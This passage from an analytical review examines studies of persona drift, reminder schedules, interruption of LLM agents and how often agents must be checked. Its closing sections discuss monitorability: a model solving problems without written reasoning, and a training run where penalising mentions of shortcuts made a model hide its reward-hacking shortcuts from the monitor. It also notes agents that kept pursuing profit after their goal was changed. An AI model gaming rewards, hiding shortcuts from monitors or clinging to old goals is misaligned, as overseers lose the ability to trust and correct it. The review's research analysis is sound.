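Here D is the divergence, g is the systematic tendency to drift or recover, η is noise of at most ε, and δ is the effect of a reminder. If D* is the equilibrium and λ is between 0 and 1, they derive the bound

|D(t) − D*| ≤ λ^t·|D(0) − D*| + (ε − δ̄)/(1 − λ)

where δ̄ is the average strength of the reminders. This cannot be correct when reminders are strong. With λ = 0.5, ε = 1, δ̄ = 2 and an initial distance of 8, the right-hand side after three turns is 1 − 2 = −1, but an absolute distance cannot be negative.

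The error is subtracting the reminders from the noise. As in the linear process described earlier, a constant push moves the resting point, here to D* − δ̄/(1 − λ), while noise only spreads the divergence around it. The effect of a single reminder fades, so two reminders can lower the equilibrium permanently only if the model keeps reading them and δ(t) stays positive.

### What the fitted equilibria show

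Dongre and colleagues estimate the equilibrium by fitting a straight line to the change in divergence:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b·D(t) + noise

The estimated equilibrium is −a/b, and they interpret a negative b as a restoring force. But b is also negative when there is no dynamic process. Suppose D at each turn is a fixed level m plus independent noise with variance σ². A high value is then usually followed by a lower one, because the next value is independent of the current one. The covariance between D(t) and the change, D(t+1) − D(t), is −σ², so the slope is −σ²/σ² = −1. The change has variance 2σ², so the line explains half of it (R² = 0.5), and −a/b equals m, the average of D.

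Most of the published estimates are close to this pattern. The multiplier in the table is 1 + b, the share of a deviation that carries over to the next turn.

| Model | Reminders | Slope b | Multiplier | R² | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.96 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.25 | −0.25 | 0.63 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | −1.05 | −0.05 | 0.49 | 14.8 |
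| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | −1.01 | −0.01 | 0.28 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −1.43 | −0.43 | 0.72 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | −2.44 | −1.44 | 0.54 | 17.6 |

The main example of a lower equilibrium is Llama 3.1 8B, whose estimate falls from 20.4 to 17.6 with reminders. However, a multiplier of −1.44 means that deviations from the equilibrium change sign and grow by 44% per turn, so taken literally, the conversation moves away from 17.6. The 70B model's estimate rises with reminders. GPT-4.1 is the reference and should barely diverge from itself, yet its estimate differs by 1.2 between the two conditions, which suggests how noisy the method is.

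These values also fit the scale of the writing task, not that of the customer conversations, where divergence averaged between 5 and 7. The writing task has eight turns and therefore seven changes, and seven pairs of numbers could produce each of the reported rank correlations. In a series this short, even a random walk, which has no restoring force, tends to give a negative slope.

The data count against runaway drift within eight turns, but they don't show whether a conversation corrects itself or its divergence merely varies with the content of each turn. An experimenter could test this by disturbing a conversation once and measuring how quickly it returns. Dongre and colleagues also did not compare one reminder with two, so the benefit of repeating a reminder is unknown.

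### Fixed and triggered reminders

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared reminder schedules directly in a larger experiment. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. After every four turns, four judges rated the student's symptoms on a clinical scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the persona largely disappeared, and the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

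Fixed reminders came after turns 8, 16 and 24. Triggered reminders came whenever the score had moved far enough from its first value, with up to five chances. Each reminder was either a two-sentence instruction to remember the persona or a repeat of the full persona description. In another condition, a monitoring model wrote an instruction about the behaviours that had faded or become too strong. The last column shows how much each method slowed the decline after turn 8.

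| Reminder | Timing | Median number | Final score | Slower decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 3 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences | Triggered | 5 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona | Fixed | 3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | Triggered | 4 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific behaviours | Triggered | 3 | 18.9 | 87% |

Triggered reminders were no better than fixed ones overall, even though the model received more of them. Leins and colleagues point out that a triggered reminder comes only after the persona has slipped, while a fixed one can come earlier. Their threshold was also low enough that the trigger fired most of the time, so a more selective trigger might do better.

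The specific instructions worked best by a wide margin, but the test was biased towards them. The monitor had access to the student's rating on each item of the scale that determined the final result, so it could tell the model exactly which ratings to raise. A separate measure of how convincing the student was would show whether the advantage is real.

Each reminder was present for one reply only and then left the transcript, and its effect was brief. On the fixed schedule, the average score changed by −0.55 with the short reminder and +0.82 with the full persona over intervals that included a reminder. Over intervals without one it fell by 4.77 and 5.19. (The intervals without a reminder include the steep initial decline, which exaggerates the contrast.)

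In additional runs, Leins and colleagues gave five fixed reminders instead of three. The decline over the whole conversation was about 1.6 points smaller with the short reminder and 0.4 points smaller with the full persona. These gains are small, and the comparison is only exploratory because the runs were separate.

### A reminder at every step

In *FinPersona-Bench*, Safder, Gull and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models an investment mandate in the system prompt. In half of the runs, they also repeated it before every decision, the most frequent schedule possible, over 200 simulated trading days. In a market without useful signals, they measured how far the portfolio's share of cash was from the mandate's target.

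Repetition reduced the average deviation from 0.391 to 0.342, but its effect depended on the mandate. It helped 17 of the 18 models under a mandate to preserve capital, 11 under a balanced mandate, and only 2 under a mandate to pursue growth aggressively. Repeating an instruction to trade decisively seems to have caused trades when there was no reason to trade. This resembles overshoot, since each repetition pushes in the same direction whether or not the agent still needs it. In a speculative bubble, repetition also lowered the share of decisions that agreed with the asset's true value, from 85.9% to 78.4%.

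Safder and colleagues attribute the benefits to preventing drift, because in a market crash the gap between the two groups became 4.4 times as large by the last quarter of the run. But their equation for the agent includes only the system prompt and current market data, not a transcript of earlier steps. If that describes the actual setup, the context doesn't grow and so can't weaken the mandate's influence. Losses build up in the portfolio, so a constant difference in behaviour could also widen the gap. In that case, the experiment is better evidence about the effect of emphasising the mandate at each decision than about forgetting.

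The best frequency also varies between models. *Omni-Life* (2026) tested assistants that watch live video and must speak up when something relevant happens. Reminders every second or every five seconds helped four of five models catch more of these moments, but the better interval differed between them. No version of the reminder helped the fifth model, Qwen3.5 Flash.

### Short reminders in a coding agent

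OpenDev, an open-source coding agent, sends reminders only when it detects a particular problem. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes eight such triggers, including a failed tool call that the agent does not retry, five or more consecutive read operations, and an attempt to finish while items remain on the to-do list. The software checks for these events after each round of tool use. If it finds one, it fills in a short template, for example with the unfinished to-do items, and adds it as a user message just before the next model call.

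Bui considered repeating the whole system prompt every few turns, but rejected this because it uses tokens on instructions the agent does not need at that moment. A short message can also state the next action, and "Read the file again" worked better than a general request to try again. Bui found that models followed reminders sent as user messages more often than those sent as further system messages.

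OpenDev limits how many times each reminder can appear. The agent receives at most two reminders about unfinished items and three about an error, and several others appear only once. Before these limits existed, some reminders appeared at every step and the agent began to loop on them. Once a reminder reaches its limit, OpenDev accepts the agent's decision, even if the problem remains.

The evidence for this design is the developer's experience. Bui reports that agents consistently began to neglect their instructions in sessions of more than 15 tool calls, and that reminders resolved each type of failure, but gives no success rates with and without reminders and no measured comparison with repeating the full prompt. The triggers suit failures that software can recognise from a single event or a short sequence. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that goal drift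 can instead emerge from actions that each look reasonable, and proposes a trained supervisor to correct it.

### A memory agent that decides when to remind

*Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to decide when to send a reminder. This memory agent reads the latest eight messages and keeps a store of requirements, facts about the environment, and earlier attempts with their outcomes. At every step it updates the store, deletes outdated entries, and then either writes a reminder for the next model call or writes nothing. In one case, a customer claimed Gold status although the records showed an ordinary membership. The main agent paid compensation when it worked alone. When the memory agent was added, it reminded the main agent to rely on the records.

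Claude Opus 4.6 was the memory agent in the main tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 37.6% to 45.9%. On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, it raised the rate from 55.0% to 61.8%. Sonnet is the weaker model, so some of this gain may come from Opus's better judgement and not from being reminded. When Opus reminded another copy of Opus, the gains were 2.4 percentage points on Terminal-Bench (two extra tasks out of 85) and 2.5 on τ²-Bench (seven out of 278). Each task was attempted only once, so differences this small could be chance.

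Wu and colleagues also varied the memory agent for Sonnet on τ²-Bench:

| What the agent receives | Airline | Retail | Telecom | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.0% | 49.1% | 55.3% | 55.0% |
| Reminder when judged useful | 78.0% | 57.0% | 57.9% | 61.2% |
| Reminder at every step | 72.0% | 58.8% | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| Whole memory store at every step | 74.0% | 52.6% | 57.9% | 58.6% |
| Reminders written without a store | 62.0% | 54.4% | 66.7% | 60.8% |

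Wu and colleagues conclude that selective reminders are better than constant ones, but the agent solved one more task overall with constant reminders. Selective reminders lead only if the three domains count equally, which gives more weight to the 50 airline tasks, where the agent solved three more with selective reminders. There is clearer evidence for selecting what a reminder contains, since a short reminder did better than the whole store, but reminders written without any store produced most of the overall gain.

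A poor memory agent can make performance worse. When an untrained Qwen3.5-27B served as the memory agent on another set of terminal tasks, the average reward fell from 0.709 to 0.693. After the model was trained, the reward rose to 0.734. Even the Opus memory agent sometimes stated guesses too confidently, repeated what the other agent already knew, or raised concerns that led to unnecessary checks.

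### What repetition costs

If reminders stay in the transcript, they take up more and more of it. Suppose an agent receives a 200-token reminder before each of 50 actions. By the end, the reminders occupy 10,000 tokens of the transcript. Because each call includes all the earlier copies, the model's inputs over the whole run contain a total of 255,000 reminder tokens. If each reminder is removed after one call, that total is only 10,000. Leins and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both use temporary reminders of this kind. But a temporary reminder influences later steps only through what the agent wrote or did while it was present.

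Emphasizing an instruction can also distract a model from its task. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) strengthened small models' attention to the system prompt instead of repeating its text. When the instruction was to answer only in French, this raised the share of fully French outputs from 31% to 94% in a 0.5-billion-parameter model. But in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of outputs whose second half discussed the instruction itself rose from 19% to 56–69%. The test forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended, which probably inflated the effect. In eight-turn conversations where replies could end naturally, later turns showed no such increase.

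Old reminders become a problem when the goal changes. If a user first forbids a coding agent to edit the tests and later allows it, ten retained copies of the prohibition may compete with the one message that lifts it. None of these studies tested contradictory reminders directly. Temporary reminders avoid the conflict, and Wu and colleagues' memory agent can delete a rule that no longer applies. But removing the old instruction may not be enough. Menon and colleagues observed agents that kept pursuing profit after their system prompt was rewritten. An agent's actions under the old goal remain in its transcript, and it may continue to imitate them.

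## When should an agent be interrupted, and how often must it be checked?

An interruption undoes or challenges what an agent has just done, whereas a reminder lets it carry on. Interrupting can rescue a run that was going to fail, but it can also spoil one that was going to succeed, so it is worthwhile only when failure is likely enough. Checking a run by reading its transcript does not disturb it, but if the checks are too far apart, a deviation can grow faster than the corrections shrink it.

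### The break-even failure rate

Suppose that a share p of an agent's runs would fail without interruptions. Interruptions rescue a share r of these runs and spoil a share d of the others. The success rate then changes by

change = p·r − (1 − p)·d

This is positive when p·(r + d) is greater than d, which gives the condition

p > d/(r + d)

If interrupting an agent rescues 30% of the runs that would have failed (r = 0.3) and spoils 10% of those that would have succeeded (d = 0.1), it helps only when the agent would fail in more than 25% of its runs. Interruptions raise the success rate of an agent that fails half the time by 10 percentage points (0.15 − 0.05), but lower that of an agent that fails a tenth of the time by 6 points (0.03 − 0.09). The same break-even formula applies to repeated review of finished answers, where c and e correspond to r and d.

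### A critic that predicted failure but did not prevent it

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested this condition with a critic, a small language model that reads an agent's run and predicts at each step whether the task will fail. They trained it on 7,636 steps from earlier runs, each labelled with the final outcome of its run. On new tasks the critic's AUROC was 0.94, which means that it would give a randomly chosen failing example a higher risk than a randomly chosen successful one 94% of the time.

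When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system interrupted the agent by either undoing its last action and letting it try again, or leaving the action in place and adding a general warning to reconsider. Each run allowed up to 15 actions and three interruptions. The tasks were questions that require several facts (HotPotQA), assistant tasks with web access and tools (GAIA), and simulated household chores (ALFWorld).

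| Agent and test | No interruption | Undo | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B, HotPotQA | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| GLM-4.7, HotPotQA | 70.3% | 68.7% | 66.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.1, HotPotQA | 64.0% | 38.5% | 36.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B, GAIA | 18.9% | 12.2% | 10.0% |
| GLM-4.7, GAIA | 34.4% | 27.8% | 31.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.1, GAIA | 46.7% | 16.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-3-8B, ALFWorld | 5.8% | 6.9% | 7.8% |
| GLM-4.7, ALFWorld | 14.7% | 15.0% | 13.4% |
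| MiniMax-M2.1, ALFWorld | 16.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

Interruptions lowered success in all six combinations on HotPotQA and GAIA, drastically for MiniMax. They made little difference on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed. The largest gain there was 2.8 points, for Qwen-3-8B with a version of the critic without rescaled confidence, which is less than the 4 points the test could reliably detect.

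A critic with a good ranking score can still interrupt many runs that would have succeeded. In one set of 100 HotPotQA runs, Qwen-3-8B would have solved 58 tasks on its own, yet 78 runs were interrupted three or more times, including at least 36 of the 58 that would have succeeded. The interruptions rescued 7 of the 42 failing runs and spoiled 11 of the 58 good ones, so r was 17%, d was 19% and the break-even failure rate was 53%. The agent's failure rate was below that, at 42%, so its success rate fell from 58% to 54%.

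Frequent checks add to this problem because each one can raise a false alarm. If a critic has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each step in a good run, a 15-step run has a 54% chance of at least one needless interruption (1 − 0.95^15).

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that an agent's reaction to being interrupted matters more than the critic's accuracy. Their estimates for a perfect critic, which would interrupt only the runs that were going to fail, support only part of this. On HotPotQA, a perfect critic would raise success to 64.7% for Qwen, 75.0% for GLM and 68.0% for MiniMax. For MiniMax, that is about 30 points higher than with the real critic, so false alarms caused most of the harm. But the gains over no interruption are only 4 to 8 points, so even perfectly targeted interruptions would rescue just 11–18% of failing runs. Letting the agent finish twice and choosing the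 better result would raise success to 68.0%, 77.0% and 75.0% respectively, but this requires a second full run and assumes a perfect judge.

### What a pilot test can predict

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running about 50 tasks with and without a critic before deploying it, to estimate p, r and d. Their pilot for Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld gave r = 12% and d = 56%, which puts the break-even failure rate at 82%. The agent failed in 89% of runs, so interruption was expected to help, and success rose by 4.7 percentage points.

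That agreement follows from the definitions. The product p·r is the fraction of all runs that were rescued, and (1 − p)·d is the fraction that were spoiled. On the runs used to calculate the rates, the condition therefore holds exactly when rescued runs outnumber spoiled ones.

A real test applies the rates to new tasks. With r and d from the pilot and the 94.2% failure rate on the full set of 202 tasks, the formula predicts a gain of about 8 points. Undoing actions actually gained 1.1 or 2.1 points, depending on the version of the critic. The prediction was right about the direction but much too high. One reason may be that so few pilot runs succeeded. The published percentages are consistent with 16 successes in 150 runs, in which case d was estimated from only 16 runs.

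The study's pooled counts for HotPotQA and GAIA are also unreliable for estimating rates. They show more rescued than spoiled runs for both Qwen and GLM, although no kind of interruption raised either agent's success on those tests. For MiniMax, the paper's stated ratio is 7.3 spoiled runs for every rescued one, but its counts are 62 and 61.

### Early and repeated interruptions

Whenever an interruption made a run fail, the agent would otherwise have succeeded within its first two steps. For example, when asked which Cantonese slang term can mean both "ghost man" and a Westerner, Qwen-3-8B immediately gave the right answer, "Gweilo". After three interruptions, it returned Chinese characters instead of the English spelling.

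Vasudev and colleagues therefore advise against interrupting in the first two steps. A stricter rule, which allowed interruptions only after step 5, gave 53.0% success on HotPotQA, about the same as the critic at its best threshold (54%) but below the 57% without interruptions. However, early interruptions also rescue some runs. Asked whether Nick Carter or Brady Seals had released more solo albums, the agent first guessed wrong, and three interruptions led it to do the research and correct its answer. On ALFWorld, undoing actions only late in the run gave 4.3% success, compared with 5.8% without interruptions and 6.9–7.9% when the critic could act at any time. Waiting therefore suits tasks that an agent often solves right away, but may not suit tasks on which it usually starts badly.

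One interruption can also lead to another. An agent that abandons a correct answer may start an unnecessary search, which the critic then flags too. With interruptions, MiniMax gave no answer in 46.1% of HotPotQA runs, up from 3.3% without them, because it used up its steps before finishing.

The experiment kept the limit at three interruptions throughout, so it does not show whether a limit of one would work better. Interruptions at random steps provide some evidence on frequency. Interrupting Qwen at 20% of steps lowered its HotPotQA success from 57.0% to 48.3%, and interrupting at half of them lowered it to 41.7%.

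### Errors that agents repair unaided

An interruption is unnecessary if the agent is about to fix the error itself. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in 1,259 recorded runs of agents that operated computers or websites. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label. The agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors (52%) without outside help.

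| Agent's model and tasks | Errors | Repaired unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | 588 | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, computer use | 343 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5, computer use | 271 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5, websites | 201 | 32.8% |

The median recovery took two steps on computer tasks and three on websites, while the longest took 78 and 48 steps, respectively. Agents usually noticed an error within about one step, so most of the variation came from the time they took to correct it.

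These figures give an estimate of how likely an agent is to recover unaided from an error that has already lasted a few steps. Of 100 errors on computer tasks, about 55 eventually disappear, at least half of them within two steps. That leaves at most 73 errors after two steps, of which about 27 will still disappear. The chance of unaided recovery is therefore 55% when an error occurs, but 38% or less if the error is still present two steps later. On websites, it falls from 33% to 20% or less after three steps.

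Waiting two steps can change whether to interrupt an agent. Suppose interrupting has a break-even rate of 53%, as in the set of HotPotQA runs above. When the error occurs, it has a 45% chance of persisting, so an interruption would do harm on average. Two steps later the chance is at least 62%, and an interruption would help. These numbers are only an illustration, because they combine rates for single errors with rates for whole runs by other agents. The example also assumes that the error is as easy to correct after the wait. This is not true of a payment or a deleted file, so actions that nobody can undo need to be checked before they happen.

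Agents completed tasks about as rarely when they repaired only some of their errors as when they repaired none. They completed 60.0% of tasks when they repaired every error, 18.0% when they repaired some and 20.6% when they repaired none. Part of this difference is probably due to easier tasks, on which agents are more likely both to repair every error and to succeed for other reasons.

Duan and colleagues also trained a predictor that uses up to five recent steps to estimate whether an agent will recover from an error. It identified 59–75% of the errors that persisted, depending on the agent's model. About 30% of the errors it predicted would persist did not, so interrupting the agent for those would be unnecessary. They did not interrupt any agents, so it remains unknown whether interrupting only for errors predicted to persist improves the final result.

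### A supervisor trained to correct drift

The critic's warning indicated that something might be wrong, without identifying the problem. More detail did not reliably help. When the agent's own model wrote an explanation for each warning, Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, but MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

The supervisor in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* is Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that watches a weaker search agent. It learns what guidance to write from the results of its own interventions. After each step, it decides whether to intervene by comparing its probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" to that question, which takes little compute. The supervisor does the more compute-intensive work of reasoning at length and writing guidance only if this check triggers it.

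To train the two-part system, the researchers return to intermediate points in earlier runs, try several interventions at each point, and let the agent continue several times after each intervention. They compare the average result with that of runs continued from the same point without help. The part that uses more compute learns to write guidance that improves on the unaided result. The part that uses less compute learns to rank points by how much interventions change the result, for better or worse. It therefore finds points where the run is sensitive to intervention, which may include some where the agent is doing well, and relies on the other part to write useful guidance at those points.

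The search agent's F1 score averaged 42.7 on seven question-answering tests. F1 measures how closely an answer's words match the reference, on a scale of 0 to 100. An untrained supervisor raised the score by 1.8 points, and the trained one raised it by 6.7 with 0.93 interventions per task. The agent needed 6.2 turns instead of 6.4. At the highest frequency of intervention, the gain was 17.1 points. The trained supervisor also added 5.9 to 15.8 points to the scores of three agents it had not trained with.

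In a system of five cooperating agents, the supervisor saw only the messages that one agent handed to the next. Here training made the difference between harm and benefit:

| Supervisor | Change in F1 | Interventions per task | Agent turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 9.2 |
| Untrained, at about a quarter of turns | −1.0 | 3.4 | 13.5 |
| Trained, at about a quarter of turns | +3.9 | 2.7 | 10.4 |
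| Untrained, at every handoff | −7.1 | 10.2 | 24.1 |
| Trained, at every handoff | +5.3 | 6.0 | 11.9 |

The agents were the same in every row, so the harm from frequent interruption depends on the quality of the interruptions as well as on how well an agent absorbs corrections. Intervening at every handoff widened the gap between the two supervisors, lowering scores with the untrained one and raising them with the trained one. With the trained supervisor, the first 2.7 interventions per task added 3.9 points, and the next 3.3 added only 1.4.

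As with the memory agent that reminded a weaker model, some of the gain may come from the supervisor's greater ability rather than from correcting drift. Comparing these results with Qwen3-8B doing the searches alone would help separate these two effects. The turn counts leave out the supervisor's reading and reasoning, and training the supervisor requires many continuations from each selected point.

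### How far apart checks can be

Errors that agents repair unaided need no outside checks. For those that grow, a simple model gives the longest safe interval. Let a deviation grow by a factor a per step, and let a check after every m steps remove a share c of it. From one check to the next, the deviation is multiplied by

a^m·(1 − c)

It shrinks over time only if this product is below 1. If a is greater than 1, taking logarithms gives

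m < −ln(1 − c)/ln(a)

With a = 1.05 and c = 0.8, the right-hand side is 32.99, so the checks can be at most 32 steps apart. The next table gives the longest interval for other values.

| Growth per step | Check removes 50% | Check removes 80% | Check removes 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 steps | 161 steps | 301 steps |
| 5% | 14 steps | 32 steps | 61 steps |
| 20% | 3 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |

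An interval close to the limit is still a poor choice if new deviations keep arising. Suppose that every step adds 1 to the deviation as well as multiplying it by a. In the long run, the deviation just before each check approaches

peak = (a^m − 1)/((a − 1)·(1 − a^m·(1 − c)))

For a = 1.05 and c = 0.8, this gives:

| Steps between checks | Multiplier from check to check | Peak deviation |
|---|---|---|
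| 1 | 0.21 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 18.7 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 70.5 |
| 30 | 0.86 | 490 |
| 32 | 0.95 | 1,602 |

With checks 32 steps apart, the deviation stays bounded but reaches about 1,600 times what a single step adds. Checking every 10 steps instead of every 20 cuts the peak by almost three quarters. Keeping the deviation acceptably small therefore usually requires much more frequent checks than keeping it bounded.

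No published study appears to have measured a or c for real agents, so these numbers cannot be used as a schedule. Someone could estimate a by introducing the same small deviation into many copies of a run and tracking how far they move from undisturbed copies. A single value might still mislead, because it would average over errors that behave differently. Duan and colleagues' agents repaired half of their errors, often within a few steps, while other errors lasted to the end of the run.

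### Missed deviations and late corrections

Suppose that each check notices the deviation only with probability h, independently of the other checks. The average deviation then shrinks only if

a^m·(1 − h·c) < 1

In the example with 5% growth, the longest interval falls from 32 steps to 26 if checks catch 90% of deviations, and to 10 if they catch half. These limits apply to the average over many runs. With checks 16 steps apart that catch half of deviations, a typical run still settles because its hits and misses roughly balance, but the average grows because in a few runs several checks in a row miss.

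It is optimistic to assume that each check has an independent chance of catching a deviation, because a monitor that cannot detect a certain kind of deviation will miss it however often it checks.

Delay also shortens the interval. Say that a reviewer measures the deviation and prepares a correction for 80% of it, which takes effect k steps later. By then the deviation has grown by a^k, so the correction removes a smaller share of it, and the condition becomes

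a^m·(1 − c·a^(−k)) < 1

The longest interval is 20 steps with a delay of five steps and 13 with a delay of ten. Delay shortens the interval when the correction is a list of specific changes to undo, because the list omits anything that goes wrong after the reviewer writes it. A correction that removes 80% of the deviation present when it arrives would keep the limit at 32 steps, although the deviation would have more time to do damage.

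### Fixed intervals and event-triggered checks

A fixed schedule has to suit the fastest deviation that might occur. If a deviation could grow by anywhere from 1% to 20% per step and each check removes 80% of it, the checks must come every 8 steps, or 125 times in a run of 1,000.

An event-triggered schedule instead starts a full check when a signal that takes little compute to measure reaches a threshold. Each check leaves a fifth of the deviation, which grows back to the threshold in 9 steps if it grows 20% per step, 33 steps at 5% and 162 at 1%. At 1% growth, the same run needs about six full checks.

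This saving depends on the lightweight monitor detecting deviations. If it misses one, it never triggers the full check, whereas a fixed schedule would still run it. Combining the two avoids this weakness because a trigger can start a check early, and a maximum interval guarantees one if the trigger does not fire.

The trained supervisor has a partial safeguard of this kind because its trigger is random. If its cheap judgement gives a point a priority v and the threshold is τ, the odds of activating the expensive part are

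[v/(1 − v)]/[τ/(1 − τ)]

With v = 0.2 and τ = 0.8, the odds of activation are 1 to 16, a chance of about 6%. Over 20 such steps, the supervisor would activate at least once in about 70% of runs, and it always intervenes once activated. A resource-intensive check that also allowed the supervisor to leave the agent alone would make these extra activations safer.

There is little direct evidence that triggers do better than fixed schedules. In Vasudev and colleagues' HotPotQA test, Qwen succeeded in 51.0% of runs when the critic chose when to interrupt and in 49.0% when interruptions came at the same rate without the critic's judgement. Without interruptions, it succeeded in 57.0%. The tests of the trained supervisor varied its threshold but did not compare it with a fixed schedule with the same number of interventions. Triggered reminders also had no clear advantage over fixed ones.

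### When correction weakens the signal

All these calculations assume that a check can detect the deviation. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls this monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A typical monitor is another AI model that reads an agent's actions and written reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

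In tests of new models before their release, the institute has tracked the properties that make such monitoring possible. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One of the weakening properties is a model's need to write down its reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

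A monitor that reads everything a model writes can still miss work the model doesn't write down. As models do more of this unwritten work, each visible step can cover more of the task, so checking every step may mean checking less often relative to the work done. The test measures what a model can do without written reasoning, but in ordinary use models may still write most of their reasoning down.

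Correction can also damage the signal directly. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts were ways of earning a high score without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

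Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If shortcuts rose by 26%, as their signs did, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, with unmentioned ones rising from 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling only from 89 to 80.

Suppose a monitor catches every shortcut the model mentions and no others, so that h falls from 0.888 to 0.636. With 5% growth and corrections of 80%, the longest interval between checks that the interval rule allows would fall from 25 steps to 14. Even 14 steps is optimistic if the model omits the same shortcut at every check.

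Google attributes the change to the penalty because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The penalty acted during training, where each correction changes the model's weights. An interruption during a run leaves the weights unchanged, and none of these studies tested whether repeated interruptions make an agent less open about its shortcuts later in the same run. The risk returns if developers train the model on records of those interruptions, because it may learn to avoid whatever triggers the monitor.
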